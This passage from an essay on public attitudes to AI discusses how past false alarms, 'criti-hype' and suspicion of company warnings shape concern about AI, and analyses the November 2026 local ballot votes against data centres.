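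Memories of past false alarms could also divide people. The model of trust described earlier predicts that a source loses credibility when it warns of a danger that doesn't appear. The best evidence of this outside the laboratory comes from tornado warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected where the rate was one standard deviation higher. People there may have been slower to take shelter, but the study measured deaths and injuries, not what people thought of the warnings.

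People disagree about which warnings about AI were false, whereas a tornado warning can be checked within the hour. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, because it feared that people would misuse it to produce fake text. It released the full version that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics remember a false alarm over a program that could barely write a coherent page. Others remember a precaution that did little harm, against a problem that did arise once later models wrote better. The first group would be more inclined to dismiss the next warning, and the second to take it seriously.

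If memory of false alarms were a strong cause of disagreement, older people should discount warnings about AI more, because they have lived through more predicted disasters. They seemed to in April 2023, when a YouGov poll found them half as likely as people under 30 to be concerned that AI could end humanity. By April 2026 that gap had closed. Older people hadn't forgotten the false alarms in three years, so memory of them can't have been a lasting barrier to concern about AI.

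Brown and Michael's interviews also suggest that people differ in whether they draw lessons from old disappointments. All the interviewees recalled that early hopes for xenotransplantation had been too high. Scientists close to the research applied the lesson to stem cells, which were then attracting similar promises. People further from the laboratory, especially those who hoped to benefit, tended to see stem cells as a new case to which the old failures didn't apply. The sample was small, but it suggests that past disappointments don't generally make ordinary people more sceptical. If the same is true of AI, the sceptics who cite its winters would more often be people who know the field, and most non-experts would judge each new promise separately.

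A third route is suspicion of the warnings themselves. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts the sellers' claims about what a technology can do but finds them frightening instead of hopeful. A critic who writes that an app can control people's minds helps the company that sells advertising on it. Vinsel also thought that criti-hype distracts from ordinary problems, such as technology that is badly maintained or doesn't work. Anyone he persuades may take an AI company's warning as an advertisement and worry less, as Cara did in the earlier example.

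Vinsel wrote almost two years before ChatGPT, when a critic who assumed that AI would soon write essays and software at a professional level was repeating a sales pitch. Much of that pitch later came true. A critic can therefore be guilty of criti-hype and still be right, because the term describes where a claim came from, not whether it is true.

Little research has tested whether people dismiss warnings about AI as publicity. The headlines about catastrophe that Hoes and Gilardi showed readers raised their concern on average, so most readers can't have dismissed them that way, but these were news headlines, not company statements. The closest evidence comes from Engagious' focus groups, in which conservatives who were unmoved by the heads of AI companies took the danger seriously after hearing about a real break-in. A direct experiment would randomly attribute the same warning to a company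 about to sell shares, a company with nothing to gain or a university, then ask readers how dangerous AI is and why they think the speaker gave the warning.

### The votes against data centres

Companies are building large numbers of data centres, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run AI models. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and often water for cooling. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict their construction, by CNBC's count (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

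The figure of 40 out of 41 counts places, not voters, so it doesn't show that opposition was nearly unanimous. Towns are also more likely to hold such a vote where a project has already annoyed people. In Annenberg's second survey that year, 61% of adults nationally opposed a data centre nearby. If opposition across the 41 places averaged 61%, and two thirds of them were within six points of that, about one place would have fallen below half by chance. The industry could therefore have lost nearly everywhere even with a substantial minority of voters on its side.

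Voters who opposed data centres cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, reasons that had little to do with chatbots. Mahoney traces the campaigns back to Black environmental organisers who have fought such projects for years. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) adds land use, local control and the speed at which AI companies are building. In Texas the argument was about public money. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that the state's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion or slightly less, and that the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end it. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

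Polling also suggests that the new opponents of data centres were not expressing a lower opinion of AI. Opposition to nearby data centres rose between Annenberg's two surveys, but the share of people expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed.

Still, AI probably affected the votes in less direct ways. A town accepts a noisy factory more readily if it brings jobs or makes something people want. A data centre employs few people once built, and most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Someone who expects AI to bring nothing good has no reason to put up with a higher electricity bill for it. Voters also had no other way to express a view on AI, because no ballot asked whether AI companies should slow down. Stanciuc quotes Senator Ed Markey's reaction that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". When a politician responds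 to a vote about power lines by threatening the heads of AI companies, voters have a reason to treat the two as one issue next time.

The votes resemble the campaigns against nuclear power in that residents could refuse a building whose benefits went mostly to people elsewhere. But residents who stopped a nuclear station also stopped the use of nuclear power in that place. A town that blocks a data centre will go on using chatbots that run in another state, so its vote is weak evidence of whether people there want AI. Pollsters could find out how much AI mattered by describing the same building, with the same demand for power and water and the same tax exemption, to two random groups of residents. One group would read that the computers inside train AI models, and the other that the computers store hospital records. Any difference in opposition between the groups would be due to AI, and the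 remaining opposition would be due to bills, water and land.
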